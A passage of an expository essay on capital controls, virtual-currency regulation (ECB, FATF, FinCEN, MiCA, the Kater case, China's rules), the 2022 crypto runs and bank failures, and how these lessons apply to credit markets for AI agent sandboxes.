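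Argentina created such a gap in January 2002, when it set an official rate of 1.4 pesos to the dollar for trade and let the market set the rate for everything else. Suppose the market rate was 2.1 pesos, or 50% higher. An exporter who earned $100,000 and changed it all at the official rate would get 140,000 pesos. By reporting only $80,000 and secretly selling the other $20,000 at the market rate, the exporter would get 154,000 pesos. The gap therefore also shows how much people can gain by cheating.

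In Chile, De Gregorio and colleagues compared the returns on Chilean and dollar deposits after removing the exchange rate risk. Between 1994 and 1997, the gap between the two returns moved between zero and about 3%. Investors would lose money by coming in for a 1% gap if the deposit requirement cost them 2.6%, so Chilean interest rates could move within that range without attracting money from abroad.

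Price gaps can mislead, though. A gap of zero might mean the border is open or nobody wants to cross it. A wide gap might come less from a strong barrier than from fear that the currency will fall. Before Malaysia's controls, a lot of money was crossing the border, yet ringgit deposits paid far more in Singapore than at home, partly because Malaysia capped its own interest rates and partly because speculators expected the currency to fall.

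An operator could use the same method on an agent economy. Suppose an hour of computing costs 10 credits inside the sandbox and $3 outside, so each credit is worth 30 cents. If the official exchange sells credits for 50 cents, the gap is 40%, and owners have a strong reason to find an unofficial seller. Stodder measured a gap in the same way using used cars, whose prices suggested that one WIR was worth about 68 centimes. But the method covers only money and things with a price. It would have missed the hotels that copied the agents' betting prices, because no asset crossed that boundary.

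### Permanent walls and temporary gates

Klein calls long-standing controls "walls" and temporary ones "gates". A government shuts Klein's gates when too much money arrives, whereas a gate in an agent economy is a supervised channel that normally stays open.

He expected permanent controls ("walls") to work better than temporary ones ("gates"). A government with permanent controls has already paid for the inspectors and records it needs, and its controls usually cover more kinds of asset, which leaves fewer ways to avoid them. Where money has moved freely, people already have foreign accounts and know how to use them. A government may also impose temporary controls too late, or give in to people profiting from the boom. Brazil taxed foreign purchases of its shares and bonds at 2% in October 2009 and raised the rate on bonds to 4% and then 6% within two weeks in October 2010, but its currency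 kept rising into the following summer.

Klein compared walls and gates in 44 countries from 1995 to 2010. The ten countries with walls around inflows grew by 4.6% a year, compared with 2.7% for the other 34. But they were much poorer, and poor countries often grow faster as they catch up. Once he adjusted for income, neither walls nor gates had a clear effect on growth, and they had little effect on most signs of a financial boom. The main exception was that surges of foreign money were less common in countries with walls.

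Kristin Forbes, in a comment published with the paper, argues that Klein's method could miss real effects. He used annual data, but she and her colleagues had found that changes in Brazil's tax affected inflows for only about three months. Governments also tend to tighten controls when inflows are high, so controls can look useless even if inflows would have been higher without them. Her objection makes Klein's result weak evidence that gates fail, though a control whose effect fades in three months is still not much of a barrier.

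Magud and colleagues reviewed more than 30 studies of capital controls. They scored each study +1 if it found that a control met a given aim and −1 if it found that the control failed, and gave more weight to studies with stronger statistics. Controls on inflows seemed to shift money towards longer-term investments and give central banks more freedom to set interest rates, but not to reduce total inflows. For outflows, they write, "there is Malaysia and there is everybody else". Eleven of the studies of inflows were about Chile, so the more favourable verdict on inflow controls depends heavily on one country. *Capital Controls* (Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2018), a later version of the review, concludes that controls fail more often than they work.

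Edison and Reinhart (2001), in *Stopping Hot Money*, used daily data to study capital controls in Brazil, Malaysia, Spain and Thailand. According to Kaplan and Rodrik, only Malaysia's controls lowered interest rates and steadied the currency, perhaps because they were the most comprehensive.

The IMF had long preferred free movement of money, but Klein reports that by 2012 it accepted capital controls once a country had exhausted its other options. Some economists wanted to go further and make them a regular tool. In the models Klein reviews, the best tax on foreign borrowing is usually between 0.4% and 5%, and he doubts that investors would notice such a small tax during a boom.

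### What carries over to agents

Chile's deposit might suit an agent economy better than it suited Chile. Unlike the Chiemgauer's holding charge, it costs the same 2.57% per entry whether the money stays for an hour or a year. An agent that brought in dollars, made one trade and left within the hour would therefore have to earn at least 2.57% on that trade to break even. But the deposit applies only at the border, so an agent that stayed inside could make a million trades without paying again. The deposit also wouldn't stop a panic, since the owners trying to get out would already have paid it.

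The case for building controls before a crisis also applies to sandboxes. If money can move freely for years before anyone tries to close a sandbox's exit, owners will already have outside accounts and trading partners. Malaysia closed its exit in a day, but it could order every bank in the country to cooperate.

A sandbox has no territory, which makes such orders harder to enforce. The operator could refuse to record credit transfers it hadn't approved, much as Malaysia forced ringgit sales through authorised firms. But it couldn't easily stop two owners from signing a contract elsewhere about who will receive credits next month. Its users could also leave more easily than Malaysians could. If it froze withdrawals for a year, new owners would probably choose a rival market.

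Brazil's experience suggests that such a freeze could deter even users it didn't affect. Forbes and her colleagues found that when Brazil raised its tax on bonds, foreign investors also bought fewer Brazilian shares, which the change didn't cover. They also cut their investments in other countries with a reputation for controls. One operator's freeze could therefore lead users to withdraw from several other agent markets.

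A sandbox also has no customs service. Officials who suspect that an invoice for machines is inflated can at least inspect the shipment and look up the price. A $500 payment from an agent to an outside firm for a market forecast is harder to check, because there are no goods to inspect and made-to-order work has no obvious market price.

The largest difference is speed. Chilean borrowers exploited the yen loophole for about six months before the central bank closed it, and the damage was modest because each loan took time to arrange. Agents could find a similar loophole and use it thousands of times before a person noticed. Software at the boundary could react just as fast, but only to the kinds of abuse its designers had thought of.

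Dornbusch compares emergency controls to trading halts on stock exchanges, and suggests that if an exchange stops for half an hour, a country might need a month. A halt in an agent market would need to last hours or days rather than seconds, however fast the agents trade, because its purpose is to give people time to find out what went wrong and decide what to do.

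## How does the law treat closed and convertible currencies?

Unlike Malaysia, the issuer of a private currency can't order banks to enforce its rules, but it has fewer legal duties while the currency stays inside its own system. Once people can exchange game gold or agent credits for ordinary money, the companies that issue or exchange them may have to register with the authorities, keep records and file reports. Regulators differ on when a currency becomes convertible, so the same token can be closed under one definition and convertible under another.

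### Three definitions

In *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012), the European Central Bank (ECB) sorted private digital currencies by their links to the ordinary economy.

| Type | Can people buy it with ordinary money? | Can they sell it back? | The ECB's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | World of Warcraft gold |
| One-way | Yes | No | Facebook Credits, at 10 cents each |
| Two-way | Yes | Yes | Second Life's Linden dollar |

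A currency's type can change. World of Warcraft gold was a closed currency in 2012, but the WoW Token later made it more like a one-way currency.

The ECB also considered what a currency can buy. In its classification, closed currencies buy only virtual goods, such as a picture of a flower sent to a friend on a social network. It thought that goods with real-world uses, such as electronic books, belonged in a separate category. Computing time also has real-world uses, so agent credits that buy it don't quite fit the closed type, even if nobody can buy or sell the credits.

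The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses only two types. In *Virtual Currencies* (2014), it calls a currency convertible if people can exchange it for ordinary money and back, and non-convertible if its rules forbid cashing out. FATF left out the one-way type because it thought only fully convertible currencies posed a significant laundering risk. A thief who spends stolen dollars on Facebook Credits gets virtual goods but has no official way to turn them back into dollars.

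FATF considers a currency convertible only as long as some people offer to exchange it and others accept. It therefore warned that a strong black market could make a "non-convertible" currency convertible in practice. Its own examples show that these categories are hard to apply. FATF listed World of Warcraft gold as non-convertible while noting that several exchanges converted it, and it classified Entropia's currency the same way despite its fixed exchange rate with the dollar.

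The third definition comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces rules against money laundering. In 2013 guidance, FinCEN called a virtual currency convertible if it has an equivalent value in real currency or acts as a substitute for real currency. This definition doesn't explicitly require a way to cash out. If an operator sold agent credits for 50 cents each and never bought them back, FATF would class them as non-convertible unless a black market appeared, but FinCEN might class them as convertible because they have a dollar price.

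### Who has to register and report?

FinCEN distinguishes users, who obtain a currency to buy things, from administrators, who issue and redeem it, and exchangers, who trade it as a business. Users do not have to register. Administrators and exchangers of a convertible currency usually count as money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, keep records and file reports.

When a currency has a central operator, FinCEN looks at whether the operator lets people transfer value to one another or from one place to another. In the earlier hotel example, one assistant paid another 12 credits, worth $6, to give up its claim to a room. If the credits are convertible, the operator has let one principal send $6 to another and would probably be a money transmitter. The two principals would still be ordinary users. If each assistant could spend its credits only on the operator's computing service,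 no value would pass between principals.

An independent exchanger can't avoid these duties by arguing that it only connects customers to the operator. FinCEN exempts some businesses that move money as part of another service, but not those whose only service is moving money.

The penalties can be criminal. The ECB reports that in 2008 the founder and two directors of E-gold, a private digital currency backed by gold, agreed to plead guilty to charges related to money laundering and running an unlicensed money transfer business. FATF describes a Manhattan exchanger, Western Express International, that converted $35 million in two virtual currencies for a cybercrime group. The company and its owner pleaded guilty to money laundering and other offences in 2013.

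An exchanger is a useful place for checks because it handles both ordinary money and virtual currency. FATF's later *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Currencies* focuses on such "gateways" to the regulated financial system. These resemble the gates in an agent economy but serve a different purpose, since a check for stolen money would not slow a run on agent credits if the owners cashing out were honest.

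### Electronic money and newer laws

A balance in dollars or euros can impose stricter duties on an operator than one in credits. Under EU law, electronic money is a claim on its issuer that other businesses accept as payment. Supervisors oversee the issuer, which must redeem the money at face value. In 2012 the ECB found no similar protection for currencies with their own units, such as Linden dollars. An operator could therefore avoid some duties by recording a balance as "12 credits" instead of "€6", as long as holders had no right to redeem the credits at a fixed value.

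The EU has since narrowed this gap with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023. MiCA covers digital tokens that people can transfer and store using blockchains or similar technology. It excludes tokens that only the issuer accepts and that holders technically cannot transfer to others, such as many loyalty points.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 covers stablecoins meant for payments and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of coins and follow rules against money laundering. These duties apply whether a person or an agent spends the coin, so they are relevant to x402 payments.

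### Casino chips that nobody could cash

Anti-laundering rules focus on whether money can leave the system, but a currency with no official way to cash out can still cause legal trouble. Big Fish Casino was a free app where people played slots, poker and blackjack with virtual chips. New players got some chips free, and those who ran out had to buy more, for $1.99 to nearly $250. Under the terms of use, the chips had no monetary value and players could not exchange them for cash. But the app let players send chips to each other, so they could sell chips outside the app and deliver them inside the game.

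Cheryl Kater bought and lost more than $1,000 worth of chips. She sued the app's owner, Churchill Downs, under a Washington state law that lets people recover what they lose in illegal gambling. The case depended on whether the chips were a "thing of value".

In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that virtual casino chips were a "thing of value" under Washington's gambling law. The state's definition includes credit that lets someone keep playing without paying, and a player who won chips didn't have to buy more. The court rejected Kater's other argument, that the chips had value because people sold them on a black market, since the terms of use prohibited those sales.

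The decision has limits because the court was deciding only whether the case could continue. It relied on the facts Kater alleged and did not consider the company's claim that players received free chips throughout the game. Washington's definition of a thing of value is also unusually broad. Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Casino Chips Have Real Value Under Gambling Law* (2018) reports that another appeals court and three district courts had decided that in-game items were not things of value under gambling laws. The other appeals case involved Maryland law, which did not let a player recover money spent on virtual gold usable only inside a game.

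Agent markets could raise the same problem. Suppose agents bet credits on how full a city's hotels will be, and their owners buy more when the agents run out. Winning saves an owner money, so the credits resemble Big Fish chips even if nobody can cash them out. The resemblance is weaker in the earlier version of this example, where nobody could buy the tokens and winning them saved nobody money. Under a law like Washington's, official sales of credits could therefore matter even if the credits can't be converted back into money.

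### China keeps game money inside games

In June 2009, China issued its first official rules on virtual currency. Xinhua's *China bars use of virtual money for real goods trading* (2009) reports that a game currency could buy only virtual goods and services from the company that issued it. Barboza (2009) adds that the rules restricted exchanging virtual currency for cash, and that officials feared virtual currency could become an alternative to the renminbi.

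The best-known example was the QQ coin, issued by the internet company Tencent. FATF later classed it as non-convertible, but merchants had accepted such coins for real goods. The game designer Koster recalls in *China Hasn't Banned Gold Farming* that many Chinese people trusted QQ coins enough to keep savings in them. A coin that buys real goods is useful outside its system even if nobody redeems it for cash. The same is true of air miles, which the ECB classed as a one-way currency.

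Koster was correcting reports that China had outlawed gold farming. The rules targeted currencies that people bought from game companies and spent elsewhere, whereas gold farmers sold currency they had earned by playing. China's later *Interim Administrative Measures for Internet Games* made this clearer. They defined virtual currency as something that users buy with legal currency and that exists outside the game program, and gold earned by playing doesn't seem to meet either condition.

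The 2009 definition also excluded game equipment, such as costumes and weapons. This is a large gap, because people can use almost any scarce item as money. If a sandbox's rules covered only its official credits, agents could pay each other with other easily traded items, such as vouchers for an hour of computing.

### A one-way currency with a two-week exit

*Key Principles on In-game Virtual Currencies* (2025) sets out the position of the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, a group of European national authorities. Under these principles, consumer law applies whenever players buy or spend a game currency that is sold for real money, even if they can never cash it out. The principles don't cover cryptocurrencies or currencies that players can get only by playing.

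Sellers should show prices in real money, without assuming a bulk discount. If credits cost €10 per hundred or €80 per thousand, the seller should list a 50-credit item at €5, not €4. Sellers should also let players choose how much currency to buy, because fixed bundles can leave players with credits they don't need.

Some of this matters less for agents, which can convert prices instantly and are unlikely to forget that credits cost money, but the right to cancel could matter more. The CPC Network holds that players can return unused currency within 14 days of buying it. If an agent market had the same rule, a user who bought 1,000 credits for €500 and spent 300 of them could get €350 back.

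That would temporarily let users turn a one-way currency back into money. Suppose users bought €2 million of credits in the past two weeks and their agents have spent 40% of them. If everyone lost confidence and cancelled, the operator would owe €1.2 million. It would need to keep that money available, even though it had never promised to buy credits back.

The principles also oppose terms that let a company unilaterally change a currency's value, or suspend an account without giving the player a way to contest the decision. Under a similar rule, a sandbox operator that needed to freeze thousands of agents within a second could probably still do so, but it would need an appeals process for owners whose agents had done nothing wrong.

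The principles are not binding and cover only video games. The directives behind them, however, apply to consumer sales more generally. Two industry groups objected the day after publication. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the main dispute is whether game currency is a "digital representation of value" or "digital content". This affects refunds, because buyers of digital content can give up their right to cancel in return for immediate access. The CPC Network argues that currency is not digital content and that companies therefore can't ask buyers to give up that right.

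### When the customer is an agent

These rules assume that a person or company holds the currency. An agent can't legally be a customer, so a gate's operator has to check the agent's principal. This is simple if one person owns one assistant. But as Reed and colleagues point out, agents can recruit other agents, including untrustworthy ones. If a travel assistant hires a search agent, which then pays a translation agent, the operator may know who owns the travel assistant but nothing about who owns the translation agent.

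Reed and colleagues also discuss the Mills Review (2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. It warns that when firms delegate decisions to AI, regulators may not be able to tell who is responsible for the results. Currency law avoids part of this problem by placing duties on the operator or exchanger, which can refuse a payment without knowing why an agent made it.

### Three agent tokens compared

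Suppose a company runs a market for computing time and is choosing between three tokens:

- **Points.** Each user gets 1,000 a week to spend on computing. Nobody can buy, sell or transfer them.
- **Credits.** The company sells them for 50 cents each and agents can pay each other with them, but nobody can cash them out.
- **A traded token.** Anyone can buy or sell it on a crypto exchange.

The table shows how the definitions would probably apply. None of them was written with agent tokens in mind.

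| Test | Points | Credits | Traded token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Closed, except that they buy a real service | One-way | Two-way |
| FATF | Non-convertible | Non-convertible, unless a black market develops | Convertible |
| FinCEN | Probably not convertible | Possibly convertible | Convertible |
| MiCA | Outside | Inside only if they use a blockchain or similar technology | Inside |
| CPC principles, by analogy | Outside, because nobody can buy them | Inside when consumers buy them | Outside, as a cryptocurrency |
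| Washington gambling law, if agents bet with them | Unclear | Probably a thing of value | A thing of value |

The credits are the hardest to classify, but a small design change, preventing agents from paying each other, could settle how to classify them. The credits would then be more like a prepaid account with the company, and the main reason to treat the company as a money transmitter would disappear. But the hotel assistants could no longer bargain over a room, which was the purpose of having a currency.

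Letting hotels accept the credits would make the credits more convertible. Hotels need ordinary money, so the company would have to redeem the credits they received. The currency would then be one-way for travellers and two-way for hotels, as the Chiemgauer is for consumers and businesses.

The agent currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose would probably count as convertible under all three definitions, because people could exchange it for ordinary money and back. Limiting withdrawals to $100,000 a day would make it safer but wouldn't change its classification, since none of the definitions depends on an amount. Before opening the exchange, the operator of even a small pilot would therefore need to find out whether it had to register.

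### Do the operator's rules or people's actions decide?

The treatment depends on which law applies. FATF looks at whether people actually exchange a currency, while FinCEN looks at whether it has monetary value or works as a substitute for money. The Ninth Circuit refused to count black-market sales of chips because the operator had banned such sales, but it ignored the operator's statement that the chips had no value.

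An operator can't be sure a token will stay closed if its status depends on what other people do. Suppose agents spend 10 million credits a month and owners secretly sell another 50,000 for dollars. Most people would still call the currency closed. If secret sales grew to 3 million a month and a website published a steady price, the credits would be convertible in practice. FATF doesn't say how much trading makes a closed currency convertible, and the operator may not be able to see the dollar payments.

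Relying on the written rules has a different weakness, because an operator could ban sales and then not enforce the ban. Kater alleged that Churchill Downs charged players a fee in virtual gold each time they transferred chips. If so, the company profited from the transfers that black-market sellers needed, but the ban in its terms still protected it from the black-market argument.

A fairer test would combine the two and depend on what the operator did once it had reason to suspect a black market. Banning sellers and limiting transfers would count in its favour, while collecting fees from suspicious transfers would count against it. An operator that had seriously tried to stop secret sales could still lose its closed status if the sales continued, but it would have a better case for being given time to register before facing penalties.

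## Did the 2022 crypto collapse stay inside crypto?

In 2022, people could exchange most crypto tokens for dollars and back, so the boundary around crypto was nearly open. Several of the largest crypto firms failed that year. Stock markets hardly reacted, but many customers lost savings, and two banks that served crypto firms closed the following March.

### How TerraUSD lost its dollar value

TerraUSD was a stablecoin backed, in effect, by another token, Luna, instead of dollars. As *Stablecoins* (2025) explains, users could destroy $1 worth of Luna to create one TerraUSD, or destroy one TerraUSD to create $1 worth of Luna. At their peaks, TerraUSD was worth about $18 billion in total and Luna more than $40 billion.

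The weakness is that the collateral loses value just when people want to redeem. In an example with invented prices, Luna trades at $50, and holders swap a million TerraUSD for 20,000 new Luna. They sell the new Luna, other owners get scared, and the price falls to $5. The next million TerraUSD now requires 200,000 new Luna, and selling those pushes the price down further.

Many people held TerraUSD to deposit it in Anchor, a lending service that paid up to 20% a year. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Schoar and Makarov, 2023) calls TerraUSD's collapse in May 2022 the first major run in crypto. A few large holders changed their positions on 7 May, others followed, and $50 billion of value disappeared in three days.

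*Stablecoins* attributes TerraUSD's collapse to an attack by traders who bet on a fall and then sold a large amount of the coin at once. But *Anatomy of a Run* uses records from exchanges and Terra's own blockchain, and finds it unlikely that one outside party manipulated the market. It attributes the collapse to growing doubts about whether the system could last. Its evidence is stronger, since *Stablecoins* relies on earlier reports.

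### How the losses spread between firms

Crypto platforms such as Celsius and Voyager Digital worked much like banks without deposit insurance. In August 2021 they offered about 9% interest on stablecoins, while most bank accounts paid almost nothing. Customers could withdraw at any time, but the platforms had put the money into risky loans and investments that were hard to sell quickly. Anyone who withdrew late might have to share the losses, so it made sense to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

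The Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023) uses bankruptcy filings to trace these runs. Celsius had put about $935 million into TerraUSD and Anchor. After TerraUSD collapsed, customers withdrew 20% of their money from Celsius and 14% from Voyager in less than two weeks.

Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, also lost money on TerraUSD and then failed. It had borrowed about $2.4 billion from Genesis, $1 billion from BlockFi, $680 million from Voyager and $75 million from Celsius. Voyager and Celsius took no collateral for their loans. Their customers started another run. Voyager's began on the day Celsius froze withdrawals, which suggests that the freeze itself spread the panic.

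Some of the rescues created new links between crypto firms. The crypto exchange FTX invested in BlockFi, and its sister firm Alameda gave Voyager a credit line. In November, FTX's customers withdrew $7.8 billion, nearly all of it in two days. BlockFi stopped withdrawals on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy.

| Platform | Largest run with daily data | Stopped withdrawals | Filed for bankruptcy | Customers owed money |
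|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 20%, 9–20 May 2022 | 12 June | 13 July | 542,000 |
| Voyager | 39%, 12 June–2 July | 1 July | 5 July | 976,000 |
| FTX | 37%, 6–11 November | 8–11 November | 11 November | 1,869,000 |
| BlockFi | 12%, 9–16 November | 11 November | 28 November | 600,000 |
| Genesis | 21%, 7–15 November | 16 November | 19 January 2023 | 341,000 |

BlockFi's worst runs probably came earlier, since it reported outflows of $4.4 billion between January and May.

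Large customers withdrew fastest. During the June run on Celsius, accounts with more than $500,000 withdrew up to 5% of their money a day, compared with about 3% for accounts with less than $67,000.

The platforms had also planned for much smaller runs. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said it had enough liquid funds for 24 average days of withdrawals, but that this covered only 80% of what customers withdrew in one day. If so, that day's withdrawals were 30 times the average. Prosecutors have charged him with fraud, so his figures may be unreliable. Celsius had tested whether it could survive a 20% outflow during a steep fall in prices. When it no longer had enough liquid funds to pass, it switched to an easier test.

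### Little effect on stock markets

*Crypto shocks and retail losses*, a BIS study by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), reports that the total value of crypto fell by more than $1.8 trillion in 2022. To see whether the losses hurt the wider economy, the study checked whether share prices fell more in countries where crypto apps were more popular. It found at best a weak relationship between crypto use and share prices in the week after each of the TerraUSD and FTX collapses. The same was true of financial conditions, a broad measure of how easily people and firms can raise money.

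This method would miss an effect that hit every country equally, and a week is a short period to study. The study also came out on 20 February 2023, 16 days before the first of the two banks announced it would close. The Chicago Fed's review, published that May, still concluded that most of the instability had stayed inside crypto, but it named both banks as exceptions.

A crypto crash could also affect other markets if people moved their money into dollar stablecoins, whose issuers would buy more government debt. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that some users did switch to stablecoins with real reserves. But *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) found no uniform shift into stablecoins in Austria during the TerraUSD crash. The clearest change was that institutions moved more bitcoin into and out of crypto companies.

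Stock markets stayed calm, but people lost savings. Cornelli and colleagues simulated every new user of a crypto app buying $100 of bitcoin a month. By December 2022, the median user would have spent $900 and lost $431. Real users may have bought more or less. They also found that the largest bitcoin holders sold in the days after each collapse, while small holders bought. About 10% of US consumers owned crypto in 2022, according to *For Crypto Assets, Buyers' Remorse in 2022* (Foster and Greene, 2023).

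### Silvergate's losses had two causes

Fortune (2023) reported that Silvergate, a California bank, got 90% of its deposits from crypto firms. Those deposits fell from $11.9 billion at the end of September 2022 to $3.8 billion three months later, according to Silvergate (2023). To pay the departing customers, the bank borrowed money and then sold $5.2 billion of bonds, losing $751 million on them.

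The loss on the bonds depended on both crypto and interest rates. Rates rose in 2022, which lowered the price of existing bonds. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that would now sell for $86. If the bank can hold the bond until it matures, it gets its $100 back. If its depositors leave, it has to sell and loses $14. The crypto withdrawals forced sales like this, which turned paper losses into real ones.

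Silvergate's results for the quarter also include a $135 million charge for bonds that it expected to sell soon. The bank took a further $196 million crypto loss, unrelated to bond prices, when it wrote off technology it had bought for a blockchain payment system. In total, it lost about $1.05 billion in three months.

On 8 March 2023, Silvergate Bank's parent company announced that it would wind down the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Review of the Supervision of Silvergate Bank* (2023) attributes the closure to the bank's dependence on a single industry, crypto, and to its rapid growth and weak management. Nearly all its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money early. As of September 2023, the closure had cost the deposit insurance fund nothing.

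### How much did crypto matter at Signature?

Signature, a New York bank with $110 billion in assets, is a harder case. It took deposits from crypto firms but held no cryptocurrency itself (FDIC OIG, *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York*, 2023). Its crypto deposits fell from $28.7 billion to $17.8 billion during 2022, which was 62% of the money that left the bank that year, according to the FDIC (2023), the agency that insures American bank deposits.

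The bank made its position worse by increasing its loans and investments by almost $14 billion that year. Its cash fell from $29.8 billion to $6.1 billion, so its lending decisions may have mattered as much as the crypto withdrawals.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on Friday 10 March, mainly for reasons unrelated to crypto. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, removed its protection against rising interest rates and relied on uninsured deposits. Signature also relied on uninsured deposits, and its customers withdrew $18.6 billion, a fifth of its deposits, on the day SVB failed.

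New York's banking regulator, Harris (2023), told the Senate that crypto firms' share of these withdrawals was roughly the same as their share of deposits. The Block's *Signature Bank didn't fail because of crypto, New York regulator says* (2023) reports her estimate that crypto firms made 20% of the withdrawals. At that share, crypto firms would have withdrawn about $3.7 billion and other depositors $14.9 billion.

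Harris concluded that the failure had nothing to do with crypto, but the figures don't prove this, because a law firm might have withdrawn its money if it thought Signature's crypto business was dangerous. According to Axios' *Signature Bank had liquidity problems years before collapse, regulator says* (2023), her own department's review said the bank "was perceived as a crypto bank". The FDIC considers poor management the root cause of the failure and the panic after Silvergate and SVB the immediate cause. Crypto seems to have weakened Signature and its reputation, but the bank would have had a better chance of surviving with more cash and fewer uninsured deposits.

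According to Harris's evidence, by Sunday Signature could count on $4.27 billion for Monday morning, but customers had already asked for at least $7.4 billion. This shortfall makes it unlikely that regulators closed the bank to discourage others from dealing with crypto, as Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature's board, claimed. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $2.4 billion.

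### When a bank failure broke a stablecoin

That same weekend, trouble also spread in the other direction, from banks to crypto. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) reconstructs the events hour by hour. On Friday night, Circle announced that $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves, about 8% of the total, was stuck at SVB. Circle normally redeems USDC for a dollar, but it largely stopped over the weekend because banks were closed. Holders could still sell to one another, and the price fell to 86 cents.

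Even if the whole deposit had been lost, 92 cents of reserves would have remained for each coin. The threat of a run helps explain why the price fell below that. If 100 coins are backed by $92 and the owners of 50 coins redeem them for a dollar each, $42 is left for the other 50 coins, or 84 cents each.

Stopping redemptions did not stop the run, because holders could sell elsewhere. A daily limit at an agent currency's official exchange would have the same weakness if owners could sell their credits privately.

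The trouble then spread to Dai, a stablecoin backed by other crypto, through a facility meant to keep prices steady. The facility automatically exchanged Dai one for one with USDC, up to 950 million USDC a day. As confidence in USDC fell, traders exchanged it for Dai and reached the limit on both Friday and Saturday. Dai's price fell with USDC's. After the facility reached its limit on Saturday, USDC dropped further than Dai, so the limit gave Dai some protection.

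Traders also swapped the cheap Dai for two smaller stablecoins, USDP and GUSD, through similar facilities. Those coins fell to about 91 and 96 cents, although neither had any money at SVB.

MakerDAO, the organisation behind Dai, voted in just over two hours to cut the daily limit to 250 million USDC and charge a 1% fee. But its rules required a 48-hour delay, so the changes took effect on Monday, after most of the panic was over. Such a delay can protect users from a hasty or hostile change, but an agent economy would also need circuit breakers that act without waiting for a vote.

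On Sunday evening, the American authorities announced that they would protect all of SVB's depositors, which also rescued USDC, a private currency. Without that guarantee, Du and colleagues point out, Circle might have had to sell government debt during a banking crisis, which could have spread the trouble back to ordinary markets.

### Why was the damage limited?

The reviews of the two banks offer only limited support for the explanation that regulation kept most banks away from crypto. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors let Silvergate become a single-industry bank without requiring formal approval, because they considered deposit-taking and lending traditional banking. Supervisors also let Signature gather $28.7 billion from crypto firms. Rules may still have discouraged banks from buying tokens or lending against them, but the reviews don't examine what banks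 would have done under looser rules.

The rival explanation is that crypto was too small and self-contained to do much harm. Cornelli and colleagues call it "largely self-referential", meaning it had little to do with the rest of the economy. Its market value fell by $1.8 trillion, but a fall in market value does less damage to others than unpaid debts. Someone who spends $60,000 of savings on bitcoin and sees its value drop to $20,000 bears the whole $40,000 loss, but if they had borrowed most of the money from a bank, the bank could lose some of it too.

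The failed platforms' debts were also small by banking standards. FTX owed its customers about $19 billion before its run, while Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Small debts to outsiders therefore probably do more than regulation to explain why the collapse did little damage outside crypto, although regulation may be one reason the debts were small.

The danger from a larger crypto sector depends on which explanation is right. If regulation limited the damage, crypto could grow tenfold without endangering banks, as long as the rules kept them apart. If crypto's small size and few outside debts limited it, growth would increase the danger even under the same rules. Cornelli and colleagues warn that the damage could have been much larger if crypto had been more intertwined with the economy. Keeping banks away from tokens also doesn't remove every link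 between them, since USDC was exposed to SVB through an ordinary bank deposit.

### Closer links since 2022

Crypto's links with conventional finance have since grown, largely through stablecoins. The New York Fed's *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026) puts the value of dollar stablecoins at about $308 billion in July 2026, up 30% since April 2025. Du and colleagues report that USDC's holdings of US government debt almost doubled between March 2023 and March 2025. They expect closer links to make contagion more likely in both directions.

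Circle has also changed where it keeps USDC's reserves. Its bank deposits are now mostly at the world's largest banks, and about 86% of the reserves are in a money market fund. Before SVB failed, that fund held no repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as government bonds. Repos now make up 69% of the fund, or about 59% of USDC's reserves. By the end of 2025, 77% of these repos went through a clearing house, a central intermediary, to borrowers that often included hedge funds.

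USDC is now less exposed to rising interest rates and to the failure of a mid-sized bank, but more exposed to its borrowers failing to repay. A run on USDC could also affect those borrowers. If holders redeemed $10 billion in a week, Circle could raise the money by not renewing some of the loans, and hedge funds would then have to borrow elsewhere or sell bonds.

In December 2025, Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, held nearly 24% of its reserves in assets such as corporate bonds, gold, bitcoin and secured loans. A crash in bitcoin could therefore directly reduce the value of the reserves backing its coin.

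The GENIUS Act's reserve rules should prevent an American payment stablecoin from being backed the way TerraUSD was. But issuers must hold those reserves in the ordinary financial system, so the coins will become more closely tied to banks and bond markets as they grow.

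## Why do bounded economies leak as they grow?

Growth has tied stablecoins more closely to banks. Growth can also open a boundary that an economy's designers want to keep closed, because a larger economy gives people more reason to build a way around it.

### When a bypass pays

Suppose an agent market forbids its users to sell credits. Some owners have spare credits that they value at 40 cents each, while companies outside would pay $1 for the computing time that a credit buys. A broker can connect them by having one agent overpay another in credits for a worthless report, while the buyer pays the seller in dollars. The broker spends $40,000 on software and accounts, plus 20 cents on each credit it moves.

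The broker makes $1 − $0.40 − $0.20 = $0.40 per credit, so the bypass breaks even at 100,000 credits and earns $360,000 at a million. In general, the profit is (*g* − *c*)*n* − *F*, where *g* is the price gap, *c* is the running cost per credit, *n* is the number of credits moved and *F* is the set-up cost. A market with only 50,000 spare credits is too small for this broker to profit from the bypass, but the broker would profit if the market grew to 20 times that size under the same rules.

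Market growth can make a bypass profitable despite a high set-up cost, but not despite a high running cost. If the operator doubles the cost of setting up the bypass, the broker breaks even at 200,000 credits, which a growing market soon passes. If the operator raises the running cost above 60 cents per credit, the broker loses money on every credit at any volume.

A bypass also narrows the price gap that makes it profitable. As brokers compete for credits, owners might ask for 55 cents and outside buyers might offer only 85. The margin is then 10 cents, too little to attract a new broker who can't move more than 400,000 credits. But a broker who has already spent the $40,000 will continue as long as there is any margin, so a bypass can persist after the gap that prompted it has narrowed.

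### How savers got round a cap

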